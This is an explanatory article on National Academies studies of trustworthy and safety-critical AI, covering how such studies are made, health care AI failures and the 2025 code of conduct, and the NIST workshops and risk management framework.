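# US National Academies studies on trustworthy AI, human-AI teaming and safety-critical machine learning

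## What the National Academies publish and how a study is made

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private, nonprofit institution that advises the US government and the public on scientific and technical questions. Since 2019 they have published a growing body of work on artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which computer programs learn their behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of this work concerns when a doctor, a pilot, a military commander or a passenger can rely on such a system. Some of the publications state the institution's formal position, while others record the views of individual workshop speakers, and the same press publishes both.

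### A private body with a public charter

Congress created the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 under a charter signed by President Lincoln. The charter's original wording, preserved in an older edition of the U.S. Code, requires the academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department calls on it. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *National Academy of Sciences* chapter, keeps that duty and the rule that the government pays the actual expenses of an investigation, beyond which the academy may accept no compensation.

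In 1916, at the President's request, the academy organized the National Research Council to support national preparedness. The Council became the institution's operating arm, which is why many older reports carry its name. The National Academy of Engineering joined under the same charter in 1964, and the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, joined in 1970. Each academy's members elect its new members.

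The Academies cannot issue regulations, and no agency has to follow their advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, which date from 1997, an agency may not use an academy committee's work if any federal agency or officer managed or controlled the committee. The academy must also publish the names of committee members, invite comment on them, gather its evidence in open meetings, release the final report and name the principal reviewers. There are exceptions for material that freedom-of-information law protects.

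The academy must make its "best efforts" to avoid conflicts of interest, but it decides for itself whether a committee is fairly balanced and whether a conflict is unavoidable. The provision covers only committees that work under an agreement with a federal agency. When a private foundation pays for a study, as one did for *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the comparable safeguards come from the National Academies' internal policies.

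### From request to release

A study begins with a sponsor who wants a question answered. Most sponsors are federal agencies, and an agency may hire the Academies without competitive bidding if it determines that no one else has the expertise and independence it needs. Staff and board members then work with the sponsor to set the cost, the duration and the statement of task, which is the written question the committee must answer. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a guide archived in 2016, an executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, work plan and budget. Its review often changes the proposal and occasionally ends it. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* lists further grounds for refusing a study, including a weak evidence base, a foregone conclusion, or a question that would require the institution to make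 value judgments.

Once the task and budget are final, sponsors have no control over how the committee conducts the study. They keep a say over its scope, because every sponsor must agree to any substantive change to a project under way. Sponsors therefore have the most influence before the committee exists, when the question is being worded. Reviewers later check that the committee answered the whole question and did not stray beyond it. When a report leaves a topic out, it is often because the statement of task did not cover it, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the committee thought the topic unimportant.

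Staff next collect suggestions for committee members from many sources. The National Academies tell prospective sponsors that they may suggest names too, but that the president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the final decision. The provisional list is posted on the National Academies' website. If the committee falls under the federal law, the public has 20 days to comment on its expertise and balance, according to the *Provide Comments on a Project* page. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not as representatives of an employer. At the first meeting, they discuss one another's possible conflicts of interest in confidence.

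The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. Members may hold strong opinions, which staff try to balance across the committee. A conflict requires an interest, usually a financial one, that the committee's work could directly affect, and it disqualifies a candidate unless the institution finds the conflict unavoidable and discloses it publicly. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that in 2017 the Academies began to print these disclosures in the reports themselves; until then they had appeared only online. Critics have disputed how well the policy works. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) found that the 14-member committee behind a report on alleged overcharges by drug makers had two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties. AI committees face a similar difficulty because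 many of the experts they need work for companies. The 2025 machine learning committee included employees of IBM and Microsoft.

The committee then gathers evidence from the scientific literature, written submissions and speakers at public meetings. Anyone may ask for the list of documents that outsiders supplied. The committee deliberates in private, and the public gets only a brief summary of each closed meeting. Any member has the right to publish a dissent.

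When the study committee is satisfied with a draft, the draft goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not know. In their review guidelines, the National Academies ask these experts to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft fulfills the study charge, rather than whether they personally agree with the findings. The committee must answer every comment but need not accept it, and one or two independent arbiters decide whether the answers suffice. At release the institution publishes the reviewers' names but keeps their comments permanently confidential, so an outsider can learn who reviewed the draft but not what they objected to or what the committee changed. The reviewers do not see the final draft before release, and nobody asks them to endorse it.

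After sign-off, the report goes to the sponsor and the public. Sponsors get no opportunity to suggest changes. The Academies make only small factual corrections soon after publication. They do not otherwise revise a finished report or withdraw it from their website, even when the science has changed, though they may commission a new study. Because AI changes so fast, each report on it needs to be read with its date in mind.

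### Which publications state the institution's position

Only a consensus study report represents the position of the National Academies, and only on the question in its statement of task. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, one such report, sets out a research agenda for machine learning in systems whose failure can injure people. It counts as the work of both the National Academies and the committee that wrote it, led by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania.

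Workshop proceedings have a more limited purpose, which is to record what participants said. *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) records a workshop that the Academies ran for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Reviewers of proceedings check that the text is accurate, that it attributes every view to a participant, and that no sentence could be mistaken for a consensus judgment. A statement in proceedings is therefore good evidence that a particular expert held that view at the time of the workshop, but not that the other participants shared it.

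A rapid expert consultation is quicker and narrower. The National Academies' guide for sponsors describes it as a response to an urgent, tightly focused question, without consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. The AI example is *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), whose three authors are responsible for its content. The institution's own news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), correctly describes the paper as a consultation "from the National Academies", but a hurried reader could mistake the three authors' judgment for the institution's. The guide also lists issue papers, which likewise cannot contain consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* describes an April 2026 meeting, requested by the National Science Foundation, that was to inform an issue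 paper on research priorities for AI security.

Special publications of the National Academy of Medicine are the easiest to misread, because they look like consensus reports and sometimes have titles that sound authoritative. *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), for example, is a special publication despite its subtitle, "Essential Guidance for Aligned Action". *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) carries the standard notice for such texts, which describes a peer-reviewed work "worthy of public attention" whose conclusions the academy does not endorse. *NAM Special Publication Provides an Overview of the Current State* includes a similar disclaimer for the academy's 2019 volume on AI in health care.

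Academy members and officers also publish opinion articles. "Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI" (2024) appeared in the academy's journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, was among the signatories. Such an article can carry great weight among scientists, but it formally represents only the views of the people who signed it.

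| Type of publication | Whose views it contains | Recommendations | Position of the National Academies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study report | The committee's, after external review | Usually | Yes, on the statement of task |
| Workshop proceedings | Those of individual speakers | Only as speakers' suggestions | No |
| Rapid expert consultation | The authors' | No policy recommendations | No |
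| National Academy of Medicine special publication | The contributors' | Possible, without endorsement | No |
| Opinion article | The signatories' | Possible | No |

A publication's formal standing does not show how good its evidence is. A consensus report may rest on limited data, which its committee should then acknowledge, and a workshop speaker may present a careful experiment.

### The vocabulary of safety

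The AI studies draw on safety engineering, where several everyday words have narrow meanings. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its main definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. *Harm* in this sense usually means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. This definition excludes unfair loan decisions and invasions of privacy, though public debate about AI often counts them as harms.

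*Risk* combines the frequency of harm with its severity. The committee did not fix a formula, but the simplest is frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose a plant has one chance in 10,000 each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and a type of machine kills one person every ten years. Both carry a risk of 0.1 expected deaths a year. Many people would still regard the plant as worse, and one cannot show by arithmetic that they are wrong.

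*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to discuss where to set it. A military mission, for example, may justify a risk that an airline may not take with the same aircraft. Setting the limit too high endangers people, but setting it too low can stifle invention. A system is *safe* when its risk is below the tolerable level, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The standard can be demanding, as in commercial aviation, where the fatality risk on jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would travel for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

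*Reliability* is the consistency with which a system performs its specified function. It often contributes to safety, but a system can have one without the other. A railway signal that turns red at every minor fault is unreliable but safe. An automatic brake can work exactly as specified on every trip and still injure someone, because its designers never considered a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Traditional functional-safety standards focus on faults and set targets for how dependable each protective function must be, in grades called safety integrity levels. ISO 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, covers cases like the brake's, in which a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. For machine learning, such situations are at least as important a source of harm as broken parts.

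A similar gap separates *verification* from *validation*. Verification asks whether engineers built the system according to its specification. Validation asks whether a system that meets the specification will do what people need in the world where they use it. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study of conventional software, explained the underlying logic with a radiotherapy machine. The requirement is that the patient receives a certain dose. The specification covers only the signals that the software sends and receives. To get from one to the other, engineers need assumptions about everything in between, including the hardware and the operator:

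specification + assumptions about the environment → requirement

Verification can establish that the software meets the first term. But if an assumption is false, bug-free software may still give the patient the wrong dose.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in use. The confidence must be justified because people can trust a system for poor reasons. Engineers commonly present the justification as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It identifies each hazard, describes the safeguard against it and supplies evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. The argument holds only for conditions similar to those the designers considered.

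The 2007 study centered its advice on this kind of argument. Its National Research Council committee regarded software as "guilty until proven innocent" and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Certification schemes of the time often inferred dependability from the developer's process, and the committee called some of the resulting claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It asked instead for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A developer should state which properties the system will have, what assumptions they depend on and what level of dependability is claimed, then support the claim with analysis as well as tests. Tests alone are seldom enough, because they cover too few of the paths through a program and give too little statistical confidence. By a standard calculation, testers need about three million hours of representative operation without a failure to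 claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours. The committee admitted that data were scarce on software failures and on which development methods work, so it relied more on engineering reasoning and qualitative experience than on measured results. It also expected that any component with compelling evidence behind it, at reasonable cost, would be small by the standards of modern software. Large neural networks do not fit that expectation well, unless engineers can place the critical safety property in a simpler component around them.

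## Health care AI: from the 2019 report to the 2025 code of conduct

The Academies' recent work on whether people can rely on AI began with medicine. The National Academy of Medicine published a broad survey of health care AI in 2019 and a code of conduct for it in 2025. Both are special publications, not consensus reports. Between those years, outside researchers found serious faults in two algorithms widely used in US health care, which made the survey's warnings seem less hypothetical.

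### The 2019 survey

*Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues, 2019) was written for people who build, buy, regulate and use medical AI, including patients. Its 27 authors came from hospitals, universities and companies. They drew on published research and press reports and ran no experiments.

US hospitals had invested heavily in electronic health records, and clinicians complained of endless clicking for modest benefit. In the foreword to the 2019 report, Jonathan Perlin and Reed Tuckson hoped that AI would be the "payback". For example, a computer could watch every patient around the clock for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is more likely to be fatal if diagnosed late. The report also predicted that AI would help less specialized clinicians with specialists' tasks, filter out normal cases, and make up for human inattention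 and fatigue.

The report warned that a model trained on records with a systematic bias may treat the bias as normal and reproduce it. A biased product can affect patients across a country, whereas a biased clinician affects only the patients he or she sees. The foreword added that a correlation in the data does not prove a cause. The report also warned that exaggerated claims about AI in medicine could bring on another "AI winter", one of the periods when disappointment had dried up interest and funding for AI research.

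The National Academies Press reissued the book in 2022. In its closing chapter, Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues (2022) called the methods for validating health data "often ad hoc". They wanted developers to disclose, at least to an independent checker, where their data came from and what the data meant. They also singled out consumer health apps, which are more likely to run without a clinician and are treated by regulators as entertainment.

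Several of the recommendations concern transparency, a word the report says people use too loosely. It distinguishes between openness about data, about the algorithm and about performance. Developers should always describe their data and report how well the tool performs. How much they need to reveal about how the algorithm works depends on its accuracy, the clarity of its advice, the risk to the patient and who is legally liable. An accurate, low-risk tool with clear advice could therefore remain partly opaque.

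For the near term, Matheny and colleagues favored tools that support clinicians over tools that replace them, with a human able to override the machine. They wanted stricter regulation for tools that posed more risk, acted more independently or kept changing as they learned. They also wanted hospitals to choose AI only where simpler methods would not work as well. The closing chapter suggested a neutral body to review health AI products while protecting developers' trade secrets. These positions are sensible, but the book mostly lists what people should evaluate and seldom specifies how well a tool must perform.

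### Two failures in wide use

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. An algorithm often picks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely sold product had given to primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's actual health, measured by chronic conditions and laboratory results.

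Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the program had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those it selected, rather than 17.7 percent.

The algorithm predicted medical costs, which its developer had taken as a stand-in for medical need, and did not use race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the disparity. When the researchers and the developer had it predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the disparity fell by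 84 percent in a national sample of about 3.7 million patients.

This is unusually good evidence of how a bias arises, because the researchers could see the inputs, the predictions and the outcomes. They did not follow the patients the program passed over, so the study does not measure the harm to them. The 2019 survey's main advice, to use representative data, would not have prevented the error, which came from the choice of what to predict.

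The second failure involved sepsis, which Perlin and Tuckson had used to illustrate their hopes. Epic, a leading seller of electronic health records, had built a sepsis alert using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alert on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent.

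They first measured how well the score ranked patients, using a statistic called the area under the curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the company's recommended range, the results were as follows:

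| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Stays that triggered an alert | 18 percent |
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33 percent |
| Sepsis cases that it missed | 67 percent |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12 percent |

A clinician would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Alerts could add the most for patients whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

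Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the alert before they use it. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot raise the area under the curve, however, because that measure covers every possible threshold. A fairer objection is that the study covered a single hospital and the model may have done better elsewhere, which is also a reason for each hospital to test a model on its own patients. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on local data, so the Michigan figures apply to an older version.

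### From draft to code

By then many companies, governments and medical societies had written their own principles for AI, which the academy's project set out to reconcile. Its staff and advisers reviewed research from 2018 to 2023, read guidance from governments and medical specialty societies, and interviewed experts. The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science* appeared as a discussion draft in April 2024. It acknowledged that many existing frameworks require AI to be explainable and reproducible, and that both are hard to achieve with large language models.

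People then commented through an online survey, in writing and at professional meetings. The National Academy of Medicine reports that the vast majority of survey respondents found the draft relevant, clear and concise, and that a smaller majority found it complete, robust and adaptable. Only about half thought it was sufficient to focus attention and action on the issues that mattered. The Academy does not give the number of respondents or exact percentages, and the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample.

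That result was expected, because the draft was offered as a starting point. Working groups then described what each part of the health system should do. The principles and commitments changed little. For instance, the commitments gained short titles, and the one on innovation now mentions "scalable design".

The final text came out in May 2025. In the news release, *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine Presented in New NAM Special Publication* (Korsen, 2025), the academy's president, Victor Dzau, said the text "establishes robust guidance".

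The code has two layers. Ten Code Principles describe what good health AI is like:

| Code Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Engaged | Understand people's needs, preferences and goals, and put them first from design to retirement |
| Safe | Watch continuously for harm to individuals and groups, and control it |
| Effective | Prove that the tool improves health as intended |
| Equitable | Prove that appropriate steps were taken toward fair development and fair access to benefits |
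| Efficient | Get better health from fewer resources, without damage to the environment |
| Accessible | Give everyone concerned a way to take part in each phase and in governance |
| Transparent | Publish understandable information on the tool's components, performance and outcomes |
| Accountable | Take measurable actions, document benefits and make clear who answers for harm |
| Secure | Use validated procedures to protect privacy and health data |
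| Adaptive | Keep feeding results back so that people can learn and improve |

The six Code Commitments are meant to guide decisions:

1. *Advance Humanity*: make human health and human connection the primary aims.
2. *Ensure Equity*: distribute benefits and risks fairly.
3. *Engage Impacted Individuals*: treat people as partners, with a real say, at every stage.
4. *Improve Workforce Well-Being*: renew health workers' moral well-being and shared sense of purpose.
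5. *Monitor Performance*: track how AI affects health and safety, and share the methods and evidence openly.
6. *Innovate and Learn*: adopt new tools, learn together and raise the standard of practice.

The short list is based on a theory of complex systems which holds that a few simple rules, widely followed, can change a whole system. The usual illustration is a flock of birds, in which each bird adjusts to its neighbors. But a bird can tell at once whether it is too close to the next one, while a hospital has no comparably quick way to see whether it has distributed risk fairly.

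The principles can also conflict, according to the National Academy of Medicine's chapter on applying the code. For example, privacy can conflict with equity when researchers want to reuse patient records. Asking patients to opt in gives them more control, but fewer of them consent. In a meta-analysis cited in the chapter, 84 percent consented under opt-in and 96.8 percent under opt-out. Where both procedures were explained, the rates were 21 percent for opt-in and 95.6 percent for opt-out. Those who opted in were more likely to be male, well educated and well paid, so a model trained on their records might work less well for other people.

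Another of the chapter's examples, IDx-DR, is less convincing. IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs and was the first autonomous medical AI device to win federal approval. The chapter presents it as a conflict between adaptability and accountability because the device learned from data. But a model can learn once and then stay fixed, so its maker can still be held accountable for the version it sold. The conflict becomes serious when a model keeps changing after a hospital has tested it.

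When principles conflict, the authors advise people to consult the commitments and resolve the matter with everyone affected. They would put accountability first for IDx-DR, but might put adaptability first in some life-threatening uses. This gives people a procedure for discussing a conflict, but two hospitals could follow it faithfully and reach opposite answers.

### What the code asks of each group

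The code's list for developers is the most demanding. Under the code, they should assess the likely effects of new and existing products, and put its commitments ahead of commercial gain while still meeting business needs. They should disclose where and when they collected their data and which populations the data cover. They should also supply monitoring tools, report performance, warn buyers how the product may fail, and investigate harmful errors without punishing the people who report them. The code also applies the lesson of the care-management algorithm by listing the choice of outcome to predict as a source of bias, alongside the data and the model.

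Hospitals and insurers should check that a product suits local patients, monitor it, train staff and disclose harm. Suggested measures include a dedicated quality-improvement unit for AI and an "AI timeout", a point in the workflow where someone must explicitly review the machine's output.

Clinicians should help to choose and design tools, learn their limits and know when they could be personally liable for an error. Those who influence purchasing can ask sellers to show how well a model meets the code, and can use contracts to shift liability to the developer when a model's output is wrong. The chapter's section on patient safety calls manual review a "weak approach" because busy clinicians will not consistently catch a tool's errors, which is a sharp departure from the usual reassurance that a doctor will check the result. People should therefore judge the tool's error rate on its own.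 The 2019 survey relied more heavily on human override, and the 2025 book still recommends it elsewhere, so the book is not entirely consistent. Trials of doctors working with AI have since tested the value of that human check.

The advice for patients is mostly a list of things to campaign for, including plain-language labels like those on food, a public directory of the AI tools a health system uses, access to any AI output that affects their care, and a right to opt out. Another suggestion is to give patient representatives real authority when a company's or hospital's interests conflict with patients' safety.

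Federal agencies have the strongest powers, but the items addressed to them have the softest wording, and nearly all describe what the agencies "could" do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could require labels that report real-world performance. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, could pay more readily for products that meet the commitments, or make the commitments a condition for hospitals to take part in the program. The National Institutes of Health could run a public registry of how AI systems perform, like the one for clinical trials.

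### A hospital adopts a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital wants to screen people with diabetes for eye disease in its primary care clinics, using a model that reads photographs of the retina to determine who needs to see a specialist. Under the process described in the National Academy of Medicine's chapter on the AI lifecycle, the hospital first defines the problem and how it will measure success. It then examines the data, tests the product locally, and tries it in a test environment with real data before going live. After that, it monitors the model and retires it if it fails or is no longer needed.

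| Commitment | What the hospital does | What it measures | What it discloses | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Humanity | Sets a health goal with patients and staff before buying | Patients' health, as well as the model's accuracy | What the tool is for and when not to use it | How large a health gain justifies the purchase |
| Ensure Equity | Assesses whether the tool could widen disparities | Accuracy and access for each patient group | The equity assessment, in language patients understand | The largest acceptable gap, and how many patients to test in each group |
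| Engage Impacted Individuals | Gives patients and clinicians a place in governance | Their feedback over time | The feedback, to patients, regulators and accreditors | Whether patients can veto a tool |
| Improve Workforce Well-Being | Trains staff and involves them in design | Morale, workload and reliance on the tool | How staff concerns were handled | How much extra work is too much |
| Monitor Performance | Tests locally, then keeps checking for decline | Sensitivity, specificity, harms and outcomes | Performance, including adverse events | Minimum accuracy, how often to check, when to switch off |
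| Innovate and Learn | Shares lessons and asks the developer for fixes | Whether changes improve care | Results, to other hospitals and developers | Where to report, and in what form |

Suppose the clinics screen 1,000 people, of whom 200 need a specialist. If the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) is 90 percent, it would find 180 of the 200 and miss 20. If its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) is 85 percent, it would also refer 120 of the 800 healthy people, so two in every five referrals would be unnecessary. The code calls for the hospital to know these figures but has no standard for judging whether 20 missed patients are too many.

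Measuring equity is harder. If 25 of the sick patients belong to one minority group and the model finds 20 of them, its measured sensitivity for that group is 80 percent, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be from about 61 to 91 percent. The hospital could not tell whether the model works worse for that group or the result was due to chance. It would need data on more patients, perhaps pooled with other hospitals' data, and the code does not specify how many patients would be enough.

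There are good reasons not to set a universal number. A model that misses one case in ten might greatly help a clinic whose patients rarely see an eye doctor, but it would worsen care at a hospital where specialists already examine everyone. The document also argues that no single metric suits every kind of health AI. It does ask hospitals to set measurable goals during planning, which amounts to a local threshold, but a hospital can fully meet that request with an easy goal. Requiring hospitals to publish their goals and reasons before testing would have let outsiders distinguish easy goals from hard ones without imposing one number on everyone.

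### Does a voluntary code change anything?

The code is voluntary, nobody checks whether organizations that claim to follow it do so, and it sets no threshold for compliance. A company can therefore endorse all six commitments without changing its product. The risk is greatest where the commitments conflict with financial incentives. The code describes insurers using AI to deny claims faster and in greater numbers, and an escalating exchange between insurers and care providers. It concludes that both sides will need to apply the commitments, but each has a financial reason to wait for the other to go first.

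The authors reply that critics mistake the code's purpose. The National Academy of Medicine's background chapter places forms of governance on a scale from principles, through frameworks, voluntary guidelines and standards, to laws. The authors present the code as a start near the less binding end, and accept that organizations will need more detailed guidance. They do not expect organizations to adopt the code wholesale. They prefer that each one compare its own rules with the code, because they think people support what they help to create. Shared principles might also reduce the cost of complying with many different sets of rules.

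The reply is weaker because the firmer layers did not yet exist in 2025. According to the National Academy of Medicine's chapter on what responsible AI requires, no body was responsible for setting evaluation standards for health AI, hospitals had no national standards for governing it, and developers had no standard metrics. The neutral reviewer suggested in 2019 still did not exist. The chapter's priorities include independent evaluation, certification and standard measures of safety and bias, but it leaves others to create them.

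Their preferred precedent, electronic health records, supports the critics on this point. The Academies' medical branch recommended the records in a series of influential reports on health care quality, yet in 2008 fewer than 20 percent of hospitals and physicians had adopted them. Adoption rose quickly after Congress introduced payments for adopters and penalties for non-adopters in 2009. The reports helped make the case for that law, so a code could matter in the same indirect way. But wide adoption is not enough, as only 25 percent of physicians in a 2021 survey were very satisfied with their electronic records.

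The authors drew lessons from how the government certified those records. Certifiers should test products on realistic data, ask for public evidence instead of taking a developer's word, and repeat the tests periodically. They also need safeguards against conflicts of interest when the developer pays them. Any certification of AI would face the same problems, and a model's performance can also decline as patients and clinical practice change.

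There is little evidence of uptake so far. In July 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2025) announced that it was aligning its work on medical device AI with the code, which it described as non-binding. This endorsement is significant because AAMI writes device standards, which are closer to law than the code is, but it is not fully independent because an AAMI employee had taken part in the code's working groups. *National Academy of Medicine's AI code*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, turned the code into seven steps for leaders in mental health care. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) proposed bringing nursing perspectives into the code.

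These responses show that people read the code and find it worth building on, but none measures whether a hospital rejected a bad model or patients did better. The author group included people from Microsoft, Google, Philips and UnitedHealth Group. A published audit by one of those companies of its own products against the commitments would be stronger evidence than another statement of alignment.

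In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Much like the code, it covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias and training, and it adds confidential reporting of safety incidents. The guidance is voluntary, and the two organizations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. Hospitals depend on accreditation for much of their income from public insurance, which gives an accreditor more leverage than an academy, but the Joint Commission would have to make the guidance a condition of accreditation to use that leverage.

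The FDA has expanded its guidance on AI devices while exempting more clinical software from review. In December 2024 it finalized guidance that lets a developer describe planned changes to an AI device in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This is a workable way to reconcile adaptability with accountability, because the developer commits to the tests before the model changes. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that extended its advice to a device's whole life, and in September it asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in actual use. In January 2026 it revised its policy on software that advises clinicians, widening the range of tools that companies may sell without its review.

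For those tools, the hospital's own testing and the seller's disclosures matter more. The team behind the code had praised a federal rule that requires sellers of certified electronic records to disclose how their predictive tools were developed and tested. In December 2025 the office that wrote the rule proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulation package. A hospital can still demand the same information in its purchase contract, as the code recommends, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power with a large supplier.

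## Workshops for NIST on trustworthy AI and risk management, from 2021

Within the US government, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, usually handles measurement problems such as the lack of standard metrics for health AI. It develops tests, measurements and technical guidelines. It does not regulate companies, which must follow its guidelines only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

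In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Guidance for ordinary software already existed, but AI poses further difficulties. For example, the data behind a system can change in ways that affect its behavior, and failures can be hard to detect. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a resource for organizations of any size and in any industry. NIST also paid the National Academies to hold two workshops on the subject, one before the framework came out and one after.

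### The 2021 workshop

The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) covers the first workshop, held on March 3 and 4, 2021. The agenda's subtitle was "Current Contexts, Potential Paths", but the proceedings came out in May with the subtitle "Current Contexts and Concerns". Elham Tabassi of NIST told participants that the agency wanted to move from general ethical principles to specific engineering requirements.

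Several speakers explained why this is hard. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described models that learn to recognize serious skin lesions from pictures of patients who have already had surgery. The models rely heavily on surgical scars, so they do worse on patients who still need the operation. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said more generally that a model can succeed at a task without learning the intended concept.

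They proposed different remedies. Heller wanted tests that cover a broader range of conditions. Madry doubted that technical specifications could capture everything that makes a system trustworthy, and suggested an error-reporting system like the one for medical malpractice. Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft accepted that nobody can list the right output for every input, but thought developers could check some basic conditions, such as whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University proposed identifying which changes in the data make a medical model worse, then estimating how often a hospital will encounter them. Saria's method is the most useful to a hospital because it shows where the model is safe to use. But it works only for changes that someone thinks to test, and the scars are easy to overlook.

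Saria also wanted to separate people's feelings of trust from the engineering question of whether a system behaves as intended. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust depends on how people use a tool, rather than being a property of the tool, and that it matters most when they dispute a result. If software grades a student's essay, for instance, the school should disclose that fact, explain the grade for that essay and offer an appeal. The two views are compatible, because even an accurate grading program will misjudge some essays, and allowing appeals does not make a poor program accurate.

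Speakers differed more directly on training. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University pointed to the gains from training a specialized workforce in information technology. Susan Dumais of Microsoft questioned whether anyone could adequately train all the users of AI. Chris Hart, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said that inadequate training had played a considerable role in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The accidents are a reason to take training seriously, but also to doubt that all users of AI can be trained adequately, since few will ever be as highly trained as airline pilots.

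Nicolas Economou of the company H5 cited NIST tests of software that searches for documents in lawsuits, in which the software's operators typically thought their results were more accurate than they were. Such overconfidence is a problem for any system of self-assessment, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook expected AI regulation to rely heavily on self-assessment.

In the last session, members of the planning committee gave their impressions of the discussion and named four common themes: a broader idea of measurement, independent oversight and review by the people affected, continued measurement after release, and design that allows for failure. Proceedings record opinions and do not resolve disagreements, so the dispute over training, for example, remained open.

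### The framework's characteristics and functions

NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validity and reliability are the foundation for the others, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Related subject at the 2021 workshop |
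|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so | Lesion models that rely on scars |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Safety cases for self-driving cars |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks and copes with unexpected events | Design that allows for failure |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and seek redress | Disclosure and appeals for graded essays |
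| Explainable and interpretable | Users can learn how it reached a result and what the result means | Credit models that are simple enough to understand |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information | Attacks that extract personal data from a model |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Conflicting definitions of fairness |

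The framework's practical part has four functions. A bank that wants to use AI to decide on loans would first *govern*, by making someone responsible and deciding how much risk to accept. It would then *map* the risks, including the risk that the model refuses creditworthy people, *measure* how often such errors occur, and *manage* them by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the model. Governing applies to the whole organization at every stage, while the bank would repeat the other three functions for each system.

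NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. At the second workshop, Tabassi explained that methods of assessing and reducing risk vary too much for the framework to recommend safety thresholds. The health code does not recommend safety thresholds either.

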